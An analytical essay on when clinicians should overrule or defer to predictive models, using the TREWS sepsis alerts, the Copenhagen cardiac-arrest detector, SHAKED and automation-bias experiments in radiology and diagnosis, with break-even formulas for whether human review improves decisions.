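Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a good formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which does not take broken legs into account, probably because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

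The example works because the fact is certain, the formula doesn't include it, and it almost certainly affects the outcome. A feeling that the professor has been tired lately would not meet that standard.

The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed in Nevada is close to a broken-leg case, because it was plain to see and the protocol didn't account for it. But it was a reason to reject the treatment, not the prediction. The leukaemia that Melissa Beebe cited in Sacramento is a less clear case, because leukaemia can cause a false alert but also makes infection more likely.

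Real broken legs, meaning decisive facts that a formula leaves out, are rare, and clinicians who often find them are probably wrong about most of them. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right, and broken legs cause two of its 20 errors. An expert who reversed only those two predictions would raise the score to 82. If she also reversed 28 others that felt wrong to her, and chose them no better than chance, she would correct about five more errors but reverse about 23 correct predictions, and the score would fall to about 64.

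Clinicians often reply that they use both formulas and their own judgment, so they don't need to choose. Grove and Meehl reject this as an evasion, because each patient needs a single prediction, and if the formula and the doctor disagree, that prediction can follow only one of them.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

To find out whether clinicians are right to overrule a model, researchers need a record of what clinicians thought of each alert before anyone knew the diagnosis. Few hospitals have such a record, but five Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington collected one between April 2018 and March 2020 with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS).

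TREWS is a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis from laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes, past illnesses and procedures, and medications other than antibiotics. Epic's first version did use antibiotics, which was one way a doctor's own suspicion of sepsis raised the score. TREWS's developers set the alert threshold separately at each hospital, aiming for a sensitivity of 80%.

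The software placed an icon beside the patient's name instead of interrupting the doctor with a pop-up. A doctor who clicked on the icon could see which factors had contributed to the alert and was then asked whether the patient currently had sepsis. The doctor could answer "yes" to confirm the alert or "no" to dismiss it.

The system screened 469,419 patient encounters, of which the researchers later classified 9,805 (2.1%) as sepsis. It flagged 31,591 encounters, including 8,033 of those with sepsis, a sensitivity of 82%. An alert raised the probability of sepsis from 2% to 25%, a likelihood ratio of about 16. The ratio for Epic's first version was 1.9 in the Michigan audit.

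That comparison somewhat overstates TREWS's advantage, because the Johns Hopkins figures include emergency visits and the Michigan audit covered only hospital stays. Doctors had also begun to treat some of the flagged patients before the alert appeared. Even so, TREWS was a much better model than the one Michigan's auditors tested, and is a fair example of a sound tool.

*What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* (Smith) quotes Albert Wu, one of the researchers, as saying that most earlier systems "guessed wrong much more often than they get it right". If each alert counts as a guess, TREWS was also wrong much more often than it was right. It was more useful because it gave fewer false alerts and flagged most of the patients with sepsis.

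### How well clinicians sorted the alerts

Clinicians recorded an opinion on 28,243 of the alerts, or 89%. They confirmed 10,644 alerts, and 5,388 of the patients with confirmed alerts had sepsis by the later classification. That was 71% of the patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had evaluated. The other figures in the table are calculated from these, and the rounded ones are approximate.

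| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Alert dismissed | 2,200 | 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total evaluated | 7,600 | 20,650 | 28,243 |

The clinicians dismissed about 75% of the false alerts and 29% of the true ones, so they were about 2.6 times as likely to dismiss an alert if it was false (the likelihood ratio). There were about seven correct dismissals for each wrong one.

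So the clinicians had real skill. But a patient whose alert they dismissed still had about a one in eight chance of having sepsis, six times the rate among all patients screened. Sepsis was less likely after a dismissal, but not so unlikely that clinicians could safely stop monitoring the patient.

The true skill could be higher or lower. As in the tests of Epic's second version, whether a patient counted as septic depended partly on what doctors ordered, so she was more likely to count as septic if her doctor confirmed the alert than if he dismissed it. This makes clinicians look more accurate than they were.

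The timing of the question has the opposite effect. The software asked doctors whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so the table counts a correct "no" as a mistake if the patient developed sepsis the next day.

The researchers also looked at a narrower group of 2,463 patients with sepsis. Clinicians had evaluated these patients' alerts within three hours, and nobody had ordered antibiotics beforehand. The patients later received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or left for a hospice or another hospital. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts, again 29%. Doubtful diagnoses are therefore unlikely to explain most of the wrong dismissals, though some of the 712 dismissals may still have been right when the doctor made them.

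### Which true alerts clinicians dismissed

Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient was younger, lacked the usual symptoms of sepsis, or was severely ill in a way that could hide it. Doubting an alert for a patient with no fever is reasonable, but alerts are most valuable for these patients because doctors often recognise typical cases without help.

Clinicians also dismissed more true alerts on the evening and night shifts (3 p.m. to 7 a.m.), even after the researchers allowed for differences between patients. This part of the distrust was unwarranted, because the time of day is not evidence about a patient or a model. The researchers suggest that emergency departments are busiest in the evening and that dismissing an alert may have seemed quicker than completing the forms. If so, some clinicians who dismissed alerts were not judging the model.

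Staff who had recently evaluated another alert, and those who worked in the emergency department, were less likely to dismiss a true alert. Practice may have made them better judges, or they may have become more willing to accept any alert. The analysis covered only patients with sepsis, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Kathleen Blake, an adviser to the American Medical Association, told Smith that clinicians came to trust the alerts, and she cited the developers' explanation that the software showed the factors behind each alert. That is plausible, but the hospitals did not test a version that left those factors out. They also trained staff and found local supporters before switching the system on, and either step could have built the same trust.

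### Whether following TREWS saved lives

Patients whose doctors confirmed a true alert within three hours had antibiotics ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner than other patients with sepsis, after adjustment for differences between the two groups. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that, in a 2022 study of more than 764,000 encounters at the five hospitals, patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts.

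Neither result comes from a randomised trial. Doctors determined the groups by confirming or dismissing alerts, and they tended to confirm alerts for patients with obvious sepsis and dismiss them for patients with severe and confusing illnesses. The second group would probably have had later treatment and more deaths even without any alert. Statistical adjustment can remove the part of this difference that appears in the records, but doctors also react to things that nobody writes down. A doctor who confirms an alert believes that the patient has sepsis, and would often have ordered antibiotics soon anyway.

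The people who evaluated TREWS also stood to gain from it. Suchi Saria, who led the work, is the founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, which sells the system, according to Healthcare Dive. Johns Hopkins University owns shares in the company, and the university, Saria and another researcher are entitled to income from the licence. This does not make the figures wrong, but Epic's experience shows why hospitals should want an outside test.

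The FDA cleared the device on 30 April 2026, almost 14 months after receiving the application, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Epic had released its first sepsis model without any such review. But the 510(k) route only requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, as CIDRAP explains, so clearance does not confirm that the system reduces deaths. CIDRAP also says the system flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, but this is a maximum, like Epic's figure of four hours.

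### A cardiac-arrest detector in Copenhagen

A randomised trial in Denmark tested whether an accurate model changes what staff do. When someone phones for an ambulance because a person has collapsed, the dispatcher has to work out whether the heart has stopped. If it has, the dispatcher can tell the caller how to give chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency service used software that analysed the call and, every second, estimated the chance of cardiac arrest.

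Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues compared the software with the dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, on 169,049 calls (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Of these calls, 1,110 were about a cardiac arrest.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

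In the trial, the system randomly showed each alert to the dispatcher or suppressed it. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software had correctly detected an arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that chance could explain. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert typically came about 20 seconds earlier.

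The alerts could add little because dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of these arrests unaided. Even full compliance would have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points. Dispatchers did not follow every alert, but the trial included so few calls that its results are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost seven points.

The dispatchers had a reason to hesitate, although Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to poor compliance and regret not having given them more training. Across both groups, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 of the arrests that the software had detected. In another 1,519 calls, the software raised a false alert and the dispatcher had sent less than the full response to a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher and the software effectively disagreed on these 1,573 calls, and the software was right in only about 3% of them.

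A dispatcher who trusted her own judgement over the alert would therefore have been correct about 97% of the time, even though the software detected more arrests overall. Whether she should still have followed the alert depends on how much worse it is to miss an arrest than to send an ambulance unnecessarily.

### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

Clinicians can also leave a sound tool unused without disagreeing with it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a Nature Medicine study of SHAKED, a system that combines several large language models to advise doctors. The study ran for four weeks in a busy emergency department and followed 1,138 patients. One unit had access to SHAKED while a parallel unit worked as usual.

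Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance five hours later.

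Yesil blames fatigue. That may be right, but time on shift is also related to how crowded the department is and how many cases a doctor has open, and the study did not randomly assign doctors to longer or shorter shifts. The doctors' odds of using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they had not lost interest in every use of it.

The decline does not show that distrust grew. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare, lists disrupted workflow and alert fatigue alongside lack of trust as reasons such tools go unused. Doctors may also have judged correctly that opening SHAKED was not worth the time. Patients stayed for an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and appropriate advice adds little if the doctor would have done the same without it.

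### When review improves on the model

Most hospitals want a clinician to check what a model produces. Whether this makes the final decisions more accurate depends on three numbers. Let a be the probability that the model's output is right, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its correct outputs that they spoil. After review, the share of right decisions is:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

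This is higher than a only if the reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil, so that (1 − a)d is greater than af. Rearranging gives the condition:

a < d / (d + f)

If reviewers correct half of the errors and spoil 5% of the correct outputs, the limit is 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs.

| Model right | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Right after review |
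|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 48 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 5 | 50 | 94.6% |

Reviewers who improve the outputs of a mediocre model make those of an excellent model worse, even when their skill is the same, because there are few errors left to correct and many correct outputs they can wrongly change.

The ratio d/f is how many times as likely reviewers are to override a wrong output as a correct one, which is the likelihood ratio of an override as a sign of error. Review helps only when this ratio is greater than the odds that the model is right. If the model is right 95% of the time, those odds are 19 to 1, so the ratio must be above 19. If the model is right 99% of the time, the ratio must be above 99.

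In this calculation, *a* must be the accuracy of the outputs that people review. TREWS was right about 95% of the time if the absence of an alert for a healthy patient counts as a correct output, but clinicians reviewed only the alerts, and only about 27% of those were true. Clinicians rejected 75% of the false alerts (*d*) and 29% of the true ones (*f*), so the limit was about 72%, far above 27%. Judged by the number of right answers, the clinicians helped a great deal, raising the share from 27% to 74%.

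### When one error is worse than the other

Counting right answers treats a missed case of sepsis as no worse than an unnecessary blood test. To correct for this, let w be the harm of spoiling a correct output divided by the harm of leaving an error in place. The condition becomes:

a < d / (d + wf)

With d at 50% and f at 5%, the limit falls from 91% to 71% if spoiling a correct output does four times as much harm as leaving an error uncorrected. If it does a quarter as much harm, the limit rises to about 98%.

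For TREWS, the break-even value of w is about 7, because staff correctly dismissed about seven alerts for each one they wrongly dismissed. A hospital would do better to act on every alert if it considers a wrongly dismissed case more than seven times as harmful as acting on a false alert. Many hospitals would probably take that view if acting means a blood test, but they should not if it means giving a large dose of fluid to everyone, including dialysis patients. A wrong dismissal is also less harmful when it only delays treatment, and all 712 patients in the narrower group eventually received antibiotics.

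In Copenhagen, obeying every alert would have meant 1,519 extra urgent ambulance responses for 54 more recognised arrests, or about 28 for each. Ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have increased by 2.7%. Recognising an arrest does not guarantee survival, and only about 30% of the patients in the trial regained a heartbeat. If recognition saved one in 20 of the extra patients (an invented figure), saving each life would take about 560 extra urgent responses. An emergency service with spare ambulances might accept that, but one already short of them could lose more patients to delays elsewhere.

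The dispatchers may have been right about nearly every alert they rejected and still have followed the wrong policy. A dispatcher handling one call at a time sees mostly false alarms. Judging whether the rare true alerts justify them requires adding up the calls and putting a value on each outcome.

### Where current models stand

Models now outperform clinicians at some well-defined tasks. In 2019, the Copenhagen software was already better than trained dispatchers at catching cardiac arrests, though it raised many more false alarms. Most alerts for rare conditions are still false, so these alerts remain well below the break-even limit unless missed cases count for much more than false alarms.

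Some systems, such as SHAKED, instead give advice about every patient. If 99% of SHAKED's outputs are right, doctors who correct half of its errors will still reduce overall accuracy by wrongly changing more than about one in 200 correct outputs. The sample was only 100, so the true rate could be as low as about 95%, which would raise that limit to about one in 38. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians rejected 29% of true sepsis alerts, although an alert about early sepsis is harder to judge than most advice.

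These limits are probably too strict for treatment advice. Reviewers called SHAKED's outputs "appropriate", but a patient often has more than one appropriate treatment, so a doctor can override the system and still treat the patient appropriately.

*AI in the Emergency Department*, a MedBound Times commentary on a recent study, calls the study genuine progress and recommends that hospitals try such AI systems in practice as a second opinion. Keeping the doctor's own view as the default protects patients from the system's errors, but it also means that patients benefit only when doctors change their minds. Copenhagen's dispatchers had this kind of second opinion from a model that was more sensitive than they were and about 20 seconds faster, and they still missed 22 of the 318 cardiac arrests for which they saw a correct alert.

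## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong predictions

When a sepsis alert sounds, nobody yet knows whether it is right, so it is hard to measure how well clinicians recognise wrong alerts. Researchers can instead test clinicians on old or invented cases with known answers, and either make the model wrong on purpose or choose cases it got wrong. In these experiments, wrong advice usually makes clinicians less accurate. Experts resist it better than novices but still follow much of it.

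### Wrong answers from language models

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

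All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no comparison group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

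In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

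CORA made enough errors that the researchers did not plant any. Judging by the study's counts, the doctors also seem to have found the questions that CORA got wrong harder. Working alone, they answered 52% of those questions correctly, compared with 73% of the others. After they saw CORA's answers, their accuracy fell to 34% on the questions that CORA got wrong and rose to 90% on the others.

Much depended on whether the doctors thought that a source supported the answer.

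| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

A supporting source made doctors more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Relying on sources was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of questions when a source supported its answer and 66% when none did. But the doctors had little protection against wrong answers that came with a convincing source. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the effect may partly reflect doctors reading sources more generously when they already found the answer plausible.

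### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Software can also mislead a reader by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The researchers had chosen the mammograms so that the software missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 women without cancer.

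On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. On the 14 false alarms, however, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, even though the software's marks were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with the software. The software had placed three marks on the images, but with low suspicion scores of 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

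Everyone read the mammograms unaided first. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose in the second round, which would also happen if the readers had become less willing to call anything suspicious. So the missing marks may not explain the whole drop in sensitivity. The drop does fit the earlier finding that American radiologists had lower sensitivity with an older kind of mammogram software than without it.

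### When the model is seldom wrong

In most of these experiments, clinicians see far more wrong predictions than a good model would make. A randomised trial in lung pathology was closer to normal use. Pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model's predictions, and *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that only 120 of the 5,264 predictions they saw were wrong. In 93 of those 120 cases, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's wrong prediction.

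In 81 of the 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. Only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong. A study that counts every match with a wrong prediction as automation bias will exaggerate how often the model misled clinicians.

Few of the pathologists had a right diagnosis to give up, though. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses could have been right (the 12 that were changed to the model's wrong answer, plus the 27 cases in which the pathologist did not repeat the model's error). At least 31% of the pathologists who had been right alone therefore adopted the model's error. Similarly, 35% of Chanda and colleagues' doctors who had been right alone gave up their answer when CORA was wrong. The harm to patients would be small because the model seldom erred, but the pathologists corrected at most 27 of its 120 errors.

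### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. A reader has limited attention and may give less of it to whatever the machine seems to have covered.

Eye-tracking partly supports this. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The same habit would be harmful when the software misses a cancer, because radiologists would then look less at the area containing it. But when Taib and colleagues' readers looked at cancers the software had missed, the rate at which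 their eyes settled on a point fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second, while sensitivity dropped by 32 points. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and assumed it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it.

Another mechanism is anchoring, in which a person's judgement stays too close to the first answer they see. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Do as AI say* that a doctor who starts with a suggested diagnosis looks for features that fit it instead of evaluating the case from scratch. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, whereas software can show its answer before they have formed a view.

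Making doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's is the cheapest protection available, according to Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan (Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*), but his own experiment supports it only weakly. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues asked six radiologists to read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered one in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they recorded their own rating first, they still changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

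The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also gave their diagnoses before seeing the AI's, and many still abandoned correct ones. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Having doctors answer first does at least leave a record of their own judgement, so a hospital can later check whether the doctor or the AI was correct when they disagreed.

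Accepting wrong advice can be reasonable. CORA was right in about 87.5% of decisions, so doctors would have done better by accepting every answer than by using their own judgement, which made them right in 82.6%. A doctor who cannot tell which answers are wrong is sensible to follow the more accurate source, even though she will repeat all of its errors. Experiments that plant errors in advice that looks reliable therefore partly measure reasonable trust.

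*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. An oncologist could check one of Watson's drug recommendations against the label in a minute, but checking a fluently written diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of checking may also explain why doctors sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. In one trial, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the trial did not test why the doctors benefited so little from using it.

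### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

If doctors follow wrong advice because they cannot see where it came from, an explanation should help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

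Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an overlay on the X-ray that shows which areas most influenced the model.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as the ordinary model raised it. If these effects held for any mix of biased and ordinary predictions, a model without heatmaps would make clinicians less accurate overall once about one in five of its predictions was biased in this way. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

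The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss, which could be chance. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team meant the heatmaps to be obviously wrong, with the model focused entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density as an example of what a heatmap highlighted in patients over 80. These heatmaps were good evidence against the whole model, but most of the clinicians did not use that evidence.

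Pesapane and colleagues found the opposite. Their radiologists followed altered AI ratings about half as often when they also saw heatmaps. The rate fell from 36% to 18% when the AI came first and from 34% to 17% when it came second. These participants read images for a living, while Jabbour's were mostly generalists who may not have known what a heatmap means. But there were only six radiologists, and they always did the heatmap readings last, after two earlier rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

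Other studies tend to support Jabbour's result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons interpreted brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw explanations. The last increase could be due to chance. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a nurse and a screen of AI advice on drug and fluid doses. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all of the extra attention went to the advice rather than the four explanations beside it. Their later judgements of an explanation's usefulness did not match how much they had looked at it.

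A heatmap shows where a model's evidence lies but not why the model treats it as evidence. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the left lung still has to decide whether there is disease there, as she would without the heatmap. Sánchez adds that software usually produces such explanations after the prediction, as an approximation of what the model did, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer, as CORA's sources did.

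### Experts and novices

Hospitals usually justify human review by the reviewer's expertise. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much that expertise protects against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

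Gaube and colleagues ran a similar test with chest X-rays. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight cases each, with diagnostic advice that was wrong in two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

The last column of the table uses the formula from the previous section to show the model accuracy above which a group's changes would do more harm than good, if every error counts equally. The chest X-ray figures are approximate.

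| Readers | Right when the advice was right | Right when it was wrong | Review helps only if the model is right less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |
| Chest X-rays: internal and emergency medicine | 75% | 38% | 60% |
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | 90% | 50% | 84% |

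Experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong but little when it was right. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, corrected more than twice as many errors as the novices. The novices were no more likely to correct a wrong suggestion than to replace a correct one with a wrong rating, so their review provided no evidence about the quality of the suggestions.

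Neither study measured what the readers would have done without advice, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging notes for the mammogram experiment. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard to rate, part of the apparent effect comes from the cases rather than the advice.

Smaller studies found effects in the same direction. When the AI rating came first, Pesapane and colleagues' least experienced radiologists followed 42% of the altered ratings and the most experienced followed 30%, although each group had only two people. In a simulation of breast imaging decisions with 20 residents, the more advanced residents had less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*). An effect that large from so few people is probably an overestimate. In 2020 work on skin cancer, researchers tested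 several ways of combining doctors with AI and included a "rogue" AI (*Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*). The faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

Radiologists in the chest X-ray study rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. They followed wrong advice from the AI about as often as wrong advice from a human. They also rated wrong advice lower than right advice, and doctors in both groups felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong. So they had some sense that something was wrong but often did not act on it. A hospital that surveyed its staff about their trust in a model would learn little about whether they would stop its errors.

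Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of the radiologists rejected all the wrong advice and 28% accepted all of it. This is weak evidence that some doctors are critical by temperament and others gullible, because each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each one, 25% would resist both and 25% would resist neither. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a hospital could find naturally sceptical radiologists to do the checking.

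### Losing the skill to check

A clinician can correct a model's errors only if she can still do the task without it. Sánchez found just one study that directly measured whether doctors lose this ability. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at procedures done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

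The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) done without AI before it was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) done without it afterward. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the procedures.

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so it cannot establish that the software caused the fall. Once the centres had the software, doctors may have used it for some kinds of patient and not others, which would have changed who was left in the unaided group. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts. Doctors who had grown used to the software may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully on days without it.

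Even if the effect is real, patients may gain overall. In two randomised trials, such software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If detection rises by 9 points with the software on and falls by 6 with it off, it would fall overall only if doctors worked without the software in more than 60% of procedures. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. The loss would matter more for error detection, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas on her own will probably also notice fewer of those that the software misses.

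### What the laboratory leaves out

Clinicians in an experiment have only the facts that the researchers supply, and the AI usually has most of them too. The clinicians therefore lose the advantage of seeing the patient, which mattered in Adam Hart's case. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that even their simulated room did not let doctors examine a changing patient, watch her over time or discuss the case with a full team. Participants in online studies may also take less care because no patient can be harmed.

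Participants also spend little time with each model. Suppose a clinician has a one in three chance of recognising each wrong prediction. She has a 30% chance of recognising none of the three she sees in an experiment, but only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of recognising none of the 20 she sees on her ward. Patients' later diagnoses will also reveal some errors she missed at first. The nurses on a ward could therefore come to distrust a bad model even though each of them accepts most of its wrong predictions.

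Clinicians who talk to each other can notice wrong predictions sooner by combining their independent observations, but they can spread an unfounded suspicion just as quickly. None of these experiments measured either effect.

Long experience with a model helps clinicians notice only errors that eventually become visible, unlike the small errors of the British heart-risk calculator. Familiarity can also make people less watchful. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to establish their system's credibility, while a hospital model that is right 98% of the time gives its users thousands of correct suggestions. In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess call for research on how readers' behaviour changes as they gain experience with AI in real use.

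Pesapane proposes that a department collect some of this evidence itself. Radiologists would write one line each time they overrule the model or defer to it against their own judgment. After a year, they could compare those notes with the patients' actual diagnoses and see where the model fails on the department's patients.

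## Does human review work as a safeguard?

Vendors and regulators often defend a model that might be faulty by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. This defence assumes that clinicians will catch a failing model, which depends on five premises:

1. Clinicians have information that the model lacks.
2. The model's errors show in the single case.
3. Clinicians notice the errors often enough.
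4. They may act on what they notice.
5. Their doubts reach someone who can test the model.

The first four premises must all hold for review to protect the patient whom the clinician is treating. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a model's errors are visible in the single case, clinicians notice half of those, and they are free to act on 80% of what they notice. Because these rates multiply, clinicians would correct only 24% of the errors. The fifth premise is about later patients, because the model will keep making the same errors until somebody repairs it or switches it off.

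### Protecting the patient at hand

Clinicians have information that the software lacks, such as the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw in Nevada. Yet in the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, extra information seldom made experts more accurate than formulas. Those formulas mostly worked and received correct data. The British heart-risk calculator received wrong data, so a GP who remembered her patient's diagnosis had information that the software had lost. Extra information probably helps more when a model receives wrong data than when it gives slightly wrong weights to correct data.

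Whether a clinician can spot an error in a single case depends mostly on the kind of output. An oncologist could see at once that some of Watson's advice was unsafe, but a wrong heart-risk score usually looked as believable as a right one. Developers can try to expose hidden errors by showing the reasons for each prediction, but heatmaps did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

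The more often a model is right, the larger the share of its errors clinicians must notice for their review to help. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins improved on the sepsis alerts, most of which were false. But by the break-even formula, the same clinicians would have made the results worse if the alerts had nearly always been right and every error counted equally.

A defender of human review can answer that staff do not have to catch every error to discover that a model is bad. Over months on a ward, a clinician who misses most wrong predictions will probably still recognise some, but later patients benefit only if she tells somebody about them.

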